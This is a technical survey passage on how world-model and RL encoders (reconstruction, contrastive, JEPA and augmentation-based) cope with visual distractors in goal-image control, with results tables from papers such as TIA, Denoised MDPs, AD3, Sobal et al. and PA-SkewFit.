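The distances in centimetres come from only ten trials per row and vary widely, so the better result on new objects may just mean that those objects were easier to push. The other two columns come from 40 trials each. With CC-RIG, the hand-labelled pixel distance between the object and its goal position was 40% lower than with RIG, but the plain VAE distance was only 10% lower. One would expect this if much of the VAE distance came from things other than the object's position, although even so, latent distances need not be proportional to pixel distances.

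### Separate models for the task and the distractor

A second line of work still reconstructs the whole image but splits the work between two world models to deal with moving distractors. One model is meant to represent the task and the other everything else, and the policy uses only the first.

In Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), the method of Fu and colleagues, each of the two models draws a full image. A learned mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, blends them:

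redrawn image = M · (task image) + (1 − M) · (distractor image)

Three further training objectives determine which information each model encodes. The task model is trained to predict the reward. A small network is trained to predict the reward from the distractor model's latent, and the distractor model is trained to make that prediction fail. The distractor model is also trained to reconstruct the whole image by itself, because otherwise it could encode nothing while the task model encoded everything.

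Fu and colleagues tested TIA in a world of coloured blocks, where the agent had to move a blue block to a red goal among similar but irrelevant blocks. Dreamer often reconstructed a yellow distractor in place of the blue block. TIA's task model isolated the blue block and the goal, and its lead over Dreamer grew with the number of distractors. In other tasks, TIA also coped with background videos it had not seen in training, but it did worse on natural video after training on random noise. Its loss weights needed tuning for each control task. With the wrong weights, the distractor model can take over the reconstruction, leaving the policy without the information it needs.

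Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, sort information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward, since, as the first section noted, neither implies the other. Their model has a latent x for information that is both controllable and relevant, a latent y that evolves without regard to the actions, and a latent z that may respond to everything but affects only itself. The loss is

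L = L_recon + α · (KL_x + b · KL_y + b · KL_z), with b below 1

L_recon measures the errors in reconstructing the image and predicting the reward, and α sets the overall weight of the penalty on information. Because b is below 1, the loss penalizes information in y and z less than information in x. A background video can evolve without the agent's actions, so the penalty is smallest when the model encodes the video in y. The model cannot encode the robot's arm in y, because y has no access to the actions that move the arm.

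The main experiments used a simpler version without z. It averaged 598 across three control tasks with video backgrounds, compared with 407 for TIA and 228 for Dreamer. Without distractors, Dreamer scored highest of the three at 849, compared with 801 for the new method. When the camera also shook, the new method's score fell to 254 and TIA's to 152. A shaking camera moves the agent and the background together, so no mask can assign that motion to one of two pictures.

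Both methods use a reward to determine what is relevant, which is a problem for a goal-image agent. If the reward is itself a latent distance, it already includes any irrelevant detail the encoder has kept, and the task model would learn to preserve that detail. A designer could first train the encoder on tasks with a separately measured reward, but the encoder might then drop an object that matters only for a later goal.

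### Why a second agent is harder to separate

In *AD3*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of distractor. One was a video background, and the other was a recording of a second body, of the same type as the one the agent controls, moving in the same picture. The table gives average scores over four training runs on two of their tasks.

| Method | Running cheetah, video | Running cheetah, second agent | Running walker, video | Running walker, second agent |
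|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 151 | 540 | 205 | 330 |
| TIA | 432 | 474 | 293 | 264 |
| Denoised MDP | 215 | 521 | 117 | 157 |
| AD3 | 658 | 653 | 308 | 435 |

A distractor video differs from the agent in texture, motion and the area it fills. A second agent has the same shape and follows the same physics, so a model can learn almost nothing from appearance about which body is the distractor. TIA also trains its distractor model to reconstruct as much of the image as possible, which makes sense when distractors fill most of it. Two similar bodies take up about the same area, so the distractor model may reconstruct the agent instead. The remaining clue is that only one of the bodies responds to the agent's actions.

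AD3 uses this clue by inferring an action for the distractor. One network takes two successive frames and the agent's action, and outputs a short code for the change that the action doesn't explain. A second network predicts the next frame's latent from the first frame, the agent's action and the code. The code must be short because a long one could contain a copy of the next frame. AD3 then gives the agent's actions to the task model and the codes to the distractor model.

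AD3 tests whether the inferred codes matter by replacing them and leaving everything else the same. When the distractor model received the agent's own actions, the two models swapped roles and the task model lost the controlled body. When the distractor model received no actions, the task model kept both bodies. The second agent's recorded actions separated the two bodies almost cleanly, and the inferred codes did about as well.

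Rewards are limited evidence of how well an encoder separates relevant information from distractors. Dreamer doesn't separate them at all, yet with a second agent as the distractor it scored far higher than with a video, and higher than TIA and Denoised MDP on both tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that it at least retains all the usable information. But in a latent distance, the second agent's pose could count as much as the controlled agent's if the latent records both equally well.

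The table also ranks TIA and Denoised MDP on video backgrounds in the opposite order from Denoised MDP's own paper. The tasks differ, but *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) likewise describes Denoised MDP's performance under distraction as moderate and more variable.

*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) varies the difficulty of a scene by adding between one and eight objects that resemble the target. It cuts these objects out of other recordings, recolours them and pastes them in. The target's path, the actions and the goal stay the same, so each cluttered image has an exact clean counterpart.

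### Successors in 2026

Two models that split the reconstruction still have to reconstruct the whole image between them. For this reason, Byrd and colleagues stop reconstructing pixels altogether. Others have kept the decoder but used a different signal to determine what it must reconstruct.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) adds a filter to DreamerV3 that dims parts of the image before they reach the encoder. The decoder reconstructs only the filtered image. A penalty encourages the filter to block as much as possible, and a side task stops it from blocking everything by requiring the agent's last action to be recovered from the change in the encoder's output. On six control tasks with a new random video frame behind the agent at every step, TaskSense averaged 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. On clean images, it averaged 708, below DreamerV3's 777. On the running task, the filter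 concentrated on the cheetah's legs and suppressed its torso. That may suit running, but a goal image could well specify where the torso should be.

Zhang and colleagues' STARWM likewise uses attention to choose regions, but sends the rest of the image to a separate stream that helps reconstruct the image and never enters the world model. It learns which regions to choose without using reconstruction as a training signal. In a diagnostic test, the agent's actions changed an object's shape, size and colour, while the object jumped to random positions in front of random videos. DreamerV3's latent recorded the random position almost exactly, but did not retain the shape when the model predicted 15 steps ahead. STARWM discarded most of the position information and kept the shape, size and colour almost perfectly. When the object moved along a predictable path, STARWM kept the position too.

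*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems, takes a large, frozen encoder already trained by reconstruction and converts its latent into four groups, using the same two distinctions as Denoised MDPs. Only two groups receive the action, and only two feed a network that predicts the reward. On two tasks with changed backgrounds, planning scores rose from 0.09 to 0.18 and from 0.09 to 0.32, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1.

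They also ran part of the direct test from the previous section, drawing identical states in front of two backgrounds. The groups meant for irrelevant information held 79% of the resulting change in the latent on one task and 74% on the other, compared with 44% and 46% for the corresponding parts of the original latent. Their planner adds up predicted rewards and uses no goal image. A goal-image planner could measure distance over the reward-relevant groups alone, but these would still carry about a fifth to a quarter of the background's effect. Such a distance might also miss real differences between states, because Jha and colleagues did not test whether those groups capture everything that matters for the reward.

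## Encoders trained by contrast or by predicting their own features

A reconstruction objective makes the encoder record the background because the decoder must reproduce it. Contrastive objectives and JEPAs (joint-embedding predictive architectures) use no decoder and compare latents only with other latents, so the encoder can leave out background features such as the wall. It can also leave out the puck, and often does when the background is still.

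### The contrastive loss

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. It works like a multiple-choice question. Given a latent u of the present, the model must pick out the latent of the true future, v⁺, from N candidates. The other N − 1 candidates, called negatives, come from elsewhere in the data. If f(u, v) is a learned score for how well two latents match, the loss is

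L = −E[log( f(u, v⁺) / Σ_j f(u, v_j) )]

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is near zero when the model is nearly always right, and log N when it cannot tell the candidates apart. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that log N − L is a lower bound on the mutual information between present and future, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

"Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding" argues against training an encoder to reconstruct its input, because most of the information in an image is detail. An image may contain thousands of bits, while identifying its category out of 1,024 takes ten. The method is also meant to find "slow features", which last over many time steps, such as the objects in a scene. In a goal-image task, however, the slowest feature may be an irrelevant part of the background, such as wallpaper.

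### The JEPA loss and its guards against collapse

A JEPA used for control is a world model trained to reduce the error ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² between its predictor's output ẑ_{t+1} and the encoded next latent z_{t+1}. The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so it could bring this error to zero by giving every image the same latent. The loss needs another term to prevent this collapse.

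Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, use two such terms, both computed over a batch of images. For a latent with D entries, they are

variance term = (1/D) Σ_j max(0, γ − S_j)

covariance term = (1/D) Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

S_j is the standard deviation of entry j across the batch, γ is a target value, usually 1, and C_ij is the covariance of entries i and j. The variance term penalises entries that barely change from image to image. Bardes and colleagues use the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance vanishes as latents draw together, which is when the term is needed. The covariance term stops the entries from repeating the same information. VICReg was designed for still images and has a third term that pulls together the latents of two altered copies of one picture. In a JEPA, the prediction error replaces that third term.

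LeWorldModel, the latent planner from the first section, uses a single guard called SIGReg:

1. Draw 1,024 random directions in the latent space.
2. Project the latents in the batch onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
3. Measure how far each list is from a standard normal distribution, using the Epps–Pulley test.
4. Average the results and add them to the prediction error with a weight λ, normally 0.1.

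If the projections onto every direction are standard normal, the latents must form a round Gaussian cloud, so they cannot bunch together at one point. Maes and colleagues need to tune only λ, whereas an earlier planner based on VICReg had six weights. Their encoder and predictor together have about 15 million parameters and train in a few hours on one GPU.

This works well on clean images. Maes and colleagues tested the latents with a linear probe, a single linear layer trained to estimate some quantity from a frozen encoder's latents. On a block-pushing task, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.986 with the block's true position and 0.974 with the agent's, though the encoder's training loss doesn't use positions. When the researchers altered recordings partway through, the prediction error rose significantly if an object jumped to a new place, but not if it changed colour.

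The best argument for a JEPA is that its loss discourages the encoder from recording unpredictable noise. Suppose one latent entry records a background pixel that takes a new random value in every frame. The guard keeps the entry's variance at about 1, and the predictor's best guess is the entry's average, so the entry adds about 1 to the squared error at every step. An entry that records the arm's position adds almost nothing once the predictor has learned how actions move the arm. The loss is therefore lower when the encoder records the arm instead of the noise, however small the arm is in the image. A reconstruction loss would reward the encoder for recording the noise as well.

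### A moving dot in front of noise

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) tested this argument with a blurred dot that moves inside a square with sides of length 1. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, and each sequence has 17 frames. An action is the dot's step, which is at most 0.14 long.

The background behind the dot is either random pixels or small photographs. A coefficient α sets the brightness of this noise relative to the dot. The background changes every frame in the changing condition and only between sequences in the fixed condition.

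They trained the same encoder and predictor in four ways:

- VICReg, with the prediction error and the two guards described above.
- SimCLR, a form of InfoNCE in which the predicted and encoded latents of the same frame are the matching pair.
- Reconstruction, in which a decoder redraws each frame from its predicted latent.
- Inverse dynamics, in which a linear layer recovers the action from the latents of two successive frames.

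After training each system on a million sequences, they froze it and trained a linear probe to read the dot's position. The system encoded only the first frame and predicted the remaining latents from the actions, and the probe had to locate the dot at every step. The error is therefore low only if the encoder records the dot and the predictor gets its motion right.

All four methods located the dot on clean images, and also on images with changing noise once Sobal and colleagues retuned them for each noise level. With the settings chosen for clean images, reconstruction failed on changing random pixels, while VICReg and SimCLR still worked. This supports dropping the decoder for this kind of distractor.

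With fixed noise, the result reversed. VICReg and SimCLR failed to capture the dot against both random-pixel and photographic backgrounds, even after a search over 100 settings for each type and level of noise. Reconstruction kept working up to α = 1.5, and inverse dynamics did well throughout.

A second test used three dots, each in its own colour channel. One moved according to the actions, one moved at random, and one stayed still within each sequence but changed position between sequences. The table gives the probe's root-mean-square error for each dot.

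| Training method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Supervised on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

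VICReg captured the stationary dot but located the controlled one less accurately than an untrained network did. Inverse dynamics captured the controlled dot but did poorly on the stationary one, which would be a serious fault if the stationary dot marked the target. Only reconstruction came close to the supervised system on both dots. No method could follow the random dot for long, because its path can't be predicted from the first frame.

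Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy dataset, but the failure also occurs in richer scenes. In *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models*, Bui, Pippos and Dayoub (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a simulated robot arm with a cube, a drawer, a window and two buttons. Without noise, a linear probe could recover the positions of the robot's hand and the cube. With the same kind of fixed random pixels at α = 0.5, it could recover neither, though this was a single training run.

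A linear probe can also miss information that the latent encodes nonlinearly. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore used larger, nonlinear probes on simple games. In its version of Pong, LeWorldModel with its default settings encoded the slowly changing score but not the ball or the bats.

### How copying the background satisfies the loss

Sobal and colleagues explain the failure by constructing an encoder that ignores the dot and still gets a perfect loss. Suppose that the latent is simply a copy of D background values, written b. Each value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and each episode has its own b. Then:

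- Prediction: the background doesn't change, so z_{t+1} = z_t = b. A predictor that disregards the action and returns its input has an error of ‖b − b‖² = 0.
- Variance: the episodes in a batch have different backgrounds, so every entry has standard deviation σ across the batch. If σ is at least γ, the variance term is zero.
- Covariance: the copied values are independent, so C_ij is zero for every pair of different entries, apart from sampling error in a finite batch.

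None of these terms can be negative, so no encoder can achieve a lower loss. SIGReg doesn't help either, because if σ is 1, every projection of b is standard normal, as SIGReg requires. InfoNCE has the same weakness. With unlimited negative samples, its loss is lowest when matching latents coincide and all the latents together spread evenly over a sphere. Copied noise, scaled to unit length, meets both conditions.

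All these guards can be satisfied by differences between episodes. None of them requires two frames of the same episode to have different latents.

The derivation proves that copying the background is one of the best solutions, but not that it is the only one. In the moving-dot data, the action fully determines the dot's next position, so an encoder that used two entries for the dot and the rest for the background could also bring the loss to practically zero. Training doesn't find this encoder, probably because the predictor has to learn the dot's motion before those two entries stop adding to the error, whereas it can predict a fixed background by returning its input.

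Karmann and colleagues observed something like this during training. In a game with a jumping dinosaur, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing the average. By 20,000 steps the error had risen back to 1, so the encoder had lost its information about the dinosaur, and the training loss did not reflect this.

### What happens to the distance to the goal

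If an encoder copies only the background, the latent-distance reward is −‖b − b_g‖, where b and b_g are the backgrounds of the current and goal images. This reward does not depend on the positions of the arm and the puck. If the goal image has the same background, the reward is zero, its maximum, throughout the episode. It then gives the agent no learning signal, and a success test based on a distance threshold passes before the agent moves.

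If the goal image has a different background, every state is the same distance from the goal. For independent entries with a variance of 1, the expected squared distance is 2D, where D is the number of entries, so with LeWorldModel's 192 entries every state is about 19.6 from the goal. A latent planner would give every plan the same score, or in practice rank the plans by small errors in its predictions.

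Taking the goal photograph in the same room made a fixed distractor harmless in the first section's worked example, but it does not help here because the latent does not record the task at all. The usual check for collapse also misses this fault, because latents from different episodes are well spread out. The second section's direct test would detect it, because that test also compares several states in front of the same background.

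Favoring features that change slowly can also improve the distance. In the clean robot scene that Bui and colleagues used, the cube and the drawer move only when the robot moves them, while the arm moves almost constantly. A plan could therefore score well by copying the arm's pose from the goal image without touching the cube. Bui and colleagues scaled all directions of the latent space to equal variance, measured how much each one changes between successive frames, and computed the distance using only the 42 slowest directions.

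With this distance, planning success averaged over two world models and five tasks rose from 15.8% to 21.6%. They also used the distance to choose among eight action sequences proposed by a trained policy. This raised the policy's success from 69.5% to 76.7%, a gain of 7.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for the full latent distance. They point out that the method relies on a scene in which little changes unless the robot acts. It would keep a slowly changing distractor, such as daylight, and might discard a fast-moving object that matters.

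### The choice of negatives

Whether InfoNCE rewards encoding the background depends on where its negatives come from. If they come from other episodes, their backgrounds differ, so the model can identify the positive by background alone. According to their appendix, Sobal and colleagues used such negatives, taking the frames at the same time step in the other sequences of the batch. SimCLR's failure in their experiment is therefore evidence against that choice of negatives, not against contrastive losses in general.

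If all the negatives come from the same episode as the positive, every candidate has the same background. An encoder that represents only the background gives all N candidates the same score, so the loss stays at log N, the level of pure guessing. The encoder can reduce the loss only by representing something that changes during the episode.

Van den Oord and colleagues ran a comparable test on speech, where the speaker's voice is like a fixed background and the phones (individual speech sounds) are like the moving dot. They varied where the negatives came from and measured how well a linear classifier could identify phones from the latents.

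| Source of the negatives | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|
| Other recordings, various speakers | 57.3% |
| Other recordings, same speaker | 64.6% |
| The current recording only | 65.2% |
| Various speakers, current recording included | 64.6% |

Accuracy was about seven points lower when the voice alone could rule out most of the negatives. The speaker could also be identified, from among 251, with 97.4% accuracy from the latents trained with the last mixture. Adding negatives from the same recording therefore preserved information about the phones but did not remove information about the voice. In a goal-image system, such an encoder would encode both the puck and the room, so a goal photograph from another room would still add to the latent distance.

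*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) points out that InfoNCE gave better results with negatives from the same speaker, even though such negatives violate the independence assumption behind the mutual-information bound.

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, chose negatives from the same video and used the resulting latents for a reward. Two people film a scene with smartphones, one from a fixed position and one moving around. For a frame x from one camera, the matching frame x⁺ comes from the other camera at the same moment, and the negative x⁻ comes from a different time in the same sequence. Training enforces

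‖e(x) − e(x⁺)‖² + m < ‖e(x) − e(x⁻)‖²

where m is a fixed margin. The matching frames can differ in background, lighting and viewpoint, so recording these makes the left side larger. The negative often looks almost identical to x except for what has happened in between, such as the level of liquid in a cup, so the encoder has to record that.

The robot's reward falls as the latent of its camera image gets farther from the latent of the corresponding frame in a video of a person doing the task. With this reward, a real robot learned to pour from a single human demonstration. Sermanet and colleagues started from a network already trained on a large image collection and trained a separate encoder for each task, so the result can't be attributed to the choice of negatives alone.

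The single-camera version takes matching frames from within 0.2 seconds of x and negatives from further away in time. It performed worse than the two-camera version. It could also push apart two images of the same state if the arm returns to an earlier position, which would directly distort a goal distance.

Moving distractors remain a problem for any method of this kind. A person who walks through the scene makes frames from different times easy to tell apart, so encoding that person lowers the loss. A second camera doesn't prevent this if the person is visible in both views.

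### Guards that act over time

A JEPA without negatives can get a similar effect by requiring its latents to vary within an episode. Karmann and colleagues tried this with LeWorldModel by applying SIGReg along the time dimension, or over the batch and time together. They also proposed MotionJEPA, which subtracts each frame from the next, encodes the difference image, and trains a small network to predict that code from the two frames' latents. A fixed background cancels in the subtraction, so the latents must record whatever moved. SIGReg still acts on the ordinary latents, which keeps static features in them.

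The table shows Pong results with the best settings found for each variant of LeWorldModel. In the first three columns, 0 is a perfect reading by the probe and 1 is no better than guessing the average. For the last column, Karmann and colleagues changed the game's state along a straight line, measured the length of the latent's path, and divided it by the direct distance between the path's ends.

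| Method | Ball | Bats | Score | Path length ÷ direct distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 5.2 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 8.2 |
| SIGReg over time, tuned | 0.022 | 0.972 | 1.002 | 23.4 |
| SIGReg over batch and time, tuned | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 22.2 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 2.8 |

Tuning fixed LeWorldModel's failure in Pong but hardly helped in a more complex golf game. With SIGReg applied only over time, the encoder captured the ball but lost the score. With SIGReg applied over both dimensions, it captured everything, but the last column suggests that this makes goal-image control worse. If the latent moves back and forth while the state moves steadily towards the goal, the straight-line distance to the goal latent may not shrink along the way.

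Karmann and colleagues also tested goal-image planning on four tasks, with a wood-grain background that stayed fixed during each episode. MotionJEPA succeeded in 82% of trials on average, compared with 42% for SIGReg over batch and time and 20% for plain LeWorldModel. However, MotionJEPA's latent still encodes the background. In the golf game, a probe recovered the background from the latent with an error of only 0.033, so a goal photograph with a different background remains a problem.

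### When a feature helps to predict others

"Slow" is only a rough description of what a JEPA keeps. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that the loss selects features as a set. Let X_t be the whole current image and Y_t the current values of the features in some set. Among the sets that fill the latent's capacity, they show that an ideally trained encoder keeps the one that minimises

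H(Y_{t+1} | X_t) + I(X_t ; Y_{t+1} | Y_t)

The first term is the uncertainty about the set's next values that would remain even if the predictor had the whole current image. The second is the information about those values that is in the image but not in the set. The proof assumes that the guard fixes the distribution of the latents exactly and that prediction errors are Gaussian.

Their example is a cyclist at a traffic light that changes at random. Recording the light raises the first term because its next colour is unpredictable, but lowers the second term because its current colour shows whether the cyclist is about to ride or stop. An encoder that records the cyclist can therefore benefit from recording the light too.

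Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of small pictures. The latent had only three entries, so it could not hold all the features.

- In the first experiment, one of two pictures was replaced at each step, and a small light indicated which one with a reliability that the experimenters varied. The light's own next colour was always random. The more reliable it was, the more accurately a probe could read it from the latent.
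- In the second, there were two pairs of pictures, and a picture could be copied to its partner's place in the next frame. When copying became more reliable in one pair, the latent recorded that pair better and the other pair worse, although nothing about the other pair had changed.
- In the third, one group grew from 2 to 16 pictures while its average copying probability stayed the same. The latent recorded the group less and less well, and at 16 it recorded the competing pair better. The size and layout of the pictures also changed, so capacity may not be the only cause.

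The theory explains both of Sobal and colleagues' results. A fixed background adds nothing to either term, while noise that changes in every frame adds all of its uncertainty to the first term. Many moving distractors fall between these two cases because their motion is predictable. LeWorldModel's success rate at block-pushing fell to 1% when two of the sliding rectangles used by Byrd and colleagues were in view.

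In the exogenous block MDP from the first section, the background never helps to predict the part of the world that actions influence, so it enters the latent only if it is itself predictable. This can harm the task, as in the second experiment, where a distractor whose parts predict one another well can displace the puck from the latent even if the puck's motion is as predictable as before.

Other distractors are tied to the task. The arm's shadow, for example, may have no bearing on success, but an encoder that records the arm can easily predict the shadow, so it may keep both. If someone moves the lamp before taking the goal photograph, the shadow then adds to the distance. A JEPA can also drop something important. Levy and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Pendharkar in which a randomly changing cue determined which action earned a reward. The cue was barely readable from the latent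 because it was unpredictable and did not help predict anything else in the image.

The theory also suggests ways to influence which features the encoder keeps. When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one picture, the latent also recorded its partner better, at the expense of the other pair. Giving the predictor one picture as an extra input usually improved the latent's record of the partner too, but it affected how the latent recorded the remaining pictures in ways the theory does not fully explain. An action is also an extra input to the predictor, so it should favour the features that the agent affects. Levy and colleagues did not test this with real actions. In the moving-dot experiment, the predictor did receive the dot's actions, but VICReg and SimCLR still failed to record the dot in front of a fixed background.

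## Encoders trained on altered or paired images

Neither a reconstruction loss nor a JEPA's loss contains any information about what the task requires. On one view, the designer therefore has to teach the encoder what to ignore. The designer does this by training it on pairs of images that differ only in something irrelevant to the task, so that it gives both images the same latent.

A program can produce such pairs by altering recorded images, which is called augmentation, or the designer can record the same state twice in different surroundings. The argument for training on these pairs is that it directly shapes the latent distance a goal-image agent needs. If both images in every pair get the same latent, the background gap n from the first section's worked example is zero, even when the goal photograph comes from another room. But the designer must know in advance what will change, and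 must be right that those changes don't matter to the task.

### Random cropping

The simplest alteration is to shift the image slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAD, which renders each control scene at 100 × 100 pixels and gives the agent a random 84 × 84 crop. The agent receives several successive frames at once so that it can judge speed, and RAD crops them all at the same position. DrQ, from *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), shifts the image by up to four pixels and can average its Q-learning targets over several shifts. Its successor, from *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021), pads each side of the image with four pixels copied from the edge, then crops a random window of the original size.

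Cropping doesn't change what the background looks like. A blue wall is blue in every crop, so an encoder can learn to ignore the position of the crop and still record the colour. This fits the results on the Distracting Control Suite, where the cropping methods lost half their score when a faint video appeared behind the body.

Laskin and colleagues found one sign of a wider benefit. On a walking task, the encoder's attention map concentrated more on the robot's body when they trained with cropping than with other alterations or none. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) gives a different explanation for the higher scores. The control suite's camera is fixed relative to the agent's position, so tolerance to shifts adds no useful information about the task. On the running task, an agent trained without shifts made no consistent progress. Another agent trained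 with shifts for 500,000 steps and then without them, and its performance improved slightly. The shifts seem mainly to stabilise early learning.

### Overlays and randomised scenes

To teach an encoder to ignore backgrounds, the designer has to alter them. Hansen and Wang blend each camera image o with an unrelated photograph p:

o′ = (1 − α) · o + α · p

They set α to 0.5 and draw the photographs from a collection of 1.8 million scenes. Their method, SODA, trains the policy only on images without the overlay. The blended images enter a separate loss:

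L = ‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖²

The blended image and the original each pass through an encoder and small extra networks, which produce the vector u for the blended image and v for the original. The networks that produce v are slowly updated copies of those that produce u. The loss is zero when u and v point in the same direction.

A low value of this loss doesn't guarantee that the encoder's own latents are close, because the extra networks can remove the photograph themselves. A designer using a latent-distance reward would therefore have reason to measure the distance after those networks. Hansen and Wang expect the reinforcement learning loss to discourage collapse, because a policy can't earn reward if the encoder discards everything. Collapse is a greater danger when the reward is itself a latent distance, because the policy then gets the maximum reward everywhere if the encoder collapses.

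Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, use a formal condition for a harmless alteration τ:

Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s), a) for every image s and action a

The alteration must not change the value of any action. To improve performance in new scenes, the range of alterations must also be wide enough that it very likely overlaps with the changes the agent will meet.

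However, a wide range of alterations makes Q-learning unstable. If the learner randomly alters the next image s′, the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) varies between draws even though the environment hasn't changed. Altered images can also dominate training, so the network estimates values poorly for both altered and original images. Hansen and colleagues' method, SVEA, leaves the next image unaltered, trains Q on both altered and original copies of the current image, and trains the policy only on originals. A latent-distance agent would also need to compute its reward from unaltered images, or the same randomness would affect r.

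Domain randomisation changes the scene before the camera records it, usually in a simulator. The designer varies textures, lighting and camera position, which can produce changes that blending two images cannot, such as a shadow that falls differently. Hansen and Wang point out that the method assumes the randomised scenes cover whatever varies at test time. The range of variation may be too narrow to include the conditions in the real room, but widening it makes learning slower and less stable.

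*On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (2022) uses shifts, colour changes and overlays, but notes that a sizable gap remains between the altered training images and the test scenes of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark.

### Altered images in a world model

When the background changes, a latent planner's encoder may give the current image an unfamiliar latent, and its world model may then increase that error with each predicted step. Park and colleagues designed VIGOR (October 2026), whose benchmark scores appear in the second section, to address both problems.

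VIGOR splits each training batch in half. It shifts the images in one half by a few pixels, and shifts the images in the other half and overlays them with photographs. The world model starts from these latents and predicts several steps ahead. At each step, training minimises

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z^w_{t+1}‖²

where ẑ_{t+1} is the predicted latent and z^w_{t+1} is the latent of the actual next image with only a small shift. A prediction that starts from an overlaid image must therefore arrive at the latent of a nearly clean one. A second loss, adapted from SODA, aligns the directions of the encoder's latents for the two kinds of alteration.

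On two table-top manipulation tasks with distractors, VIGOR's average score fell to 88% of the full method's without the encoder loss, 46% without the prediction loss, and 33% without either. When Park and colleagues applied strong alterations to every image instead of splitting the batch, and left out the small shifts, the score on two control tasks fell to 48% of VIGOR's.

In these experiments, the training alterations did not have to resemble the test distractions closely when both affected appearance. VIGOR was trained with overlays, but its test distractions included changes of colour and lighting. It also remained robust on three control tasks when Park and colleagues replaced the overlays with random image filters or with masking of some of the image's spatial frequencies. This robustness did not extend to unseen camera rotations.

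The prediction loss is the part most relevant to goal-image planning, because a latent planner compares predicted latents with the goal latent. If the predictions no longer depend on the overlay, a new background should change the ranking of plans less. Park and colleagues did not test this, because their planner uses learned rewards and values.

### The same actions in different rooms

PA-SkewFit, by Han and colleagues, uses a latent distance as its reward. It builds on Skew-Fit, which keeps RIG's VAE and reward but trains the agent on a more diverse set of goals.

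Han and colleagues wanted an encoder with the perfect alignment described in the first section, in which two images share a latent if and only if they show the same underlying state. They therefore needed images of the same state in different surroundings. A simulated robot arm worked in three training environments, called rooms here, which differed in their backgrounds, table surfaces or the look of the objects. The procedure was:

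1. Run the current policy in one room and record its sequence of actions.
2. Start an episode in each of the three rooms and carry out the same actions there.
3. Store together the images from the same moment in each room.

Because the starting state and the effects of actions are nearly deterministic, the stored images show nearly the same state. The matching loss pulls their latents together:

L_match = E ‖ (1/B) Σ_b ψ(e(x_i^b)) − (1/B) Σ_b ψ(e(x_j^b)) ‖²

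Here x_i^b and x_j^b are images from rooms i and j after the same action sequence b, and B is the number of sequences in the batch. The function ψ projects a latent onto 1,024 random directions and takes a cosine of each result. Averages of these values depend on the shape of the latent distribution as well as its centre. The loss approximates a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, so it compares the two rooms' distributions of latents without requiring each pair to match exactly.

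An encoder could bring this loss to zero by collapsing, so a spreading loss pushes apart the latents of images x and x̃ drawn at random from the same room:

L_spread = −E ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖²

On its own, this loss would have no minimum, because the latents could move apart without limit. The full objective keeps them in check by adding both losses, with weights α₁ and α₂, to the VAE's:

L = L_recon + β · KL + α₁ · L_match + α₂ · L_spread

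PA-SkewFit's decoder receives the room number along with the latent, so it can reconstruct the wallpaper even if the latent doesn't encode it. This resembles the context latent in CC-RIG, but PA-SkewFit also explicitly trains the latents from different rooms to match.

Replaying old actions is an inefficient way to explore, so most of the data came from ordinary practice. Han and colleagues found that getting about 15% of the data from replay was enough. They devoted a sixth of exploration to replay on three tasks and a third on the door task.

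### Results in unseen rooms

The agents then worked in unseen rooms, some with videos playing in the background. The table gives the final error on each task, averaged over seven runs. The error is an angle for the door task and a distance for the others.

| Method | Reach | Door | Push | Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| Skew-Fit with RAD's cropping | 0.105 | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
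| MISA (bisimulation) | 0.239 | 0.255 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| DBC (bisimulation) | 0.185 | 0.320 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| PA-SkewFit | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| PA-SkewFit in its training rooms | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Skew-Fit trained and tested in one room | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.020 |

If we take the last row as the best achievable result, PA-SkewFit removed 53% to 64% of Skew-Fit's excess error. Cropping removed 11% to 23% on three tasks and slightly increased the error on the fourth.

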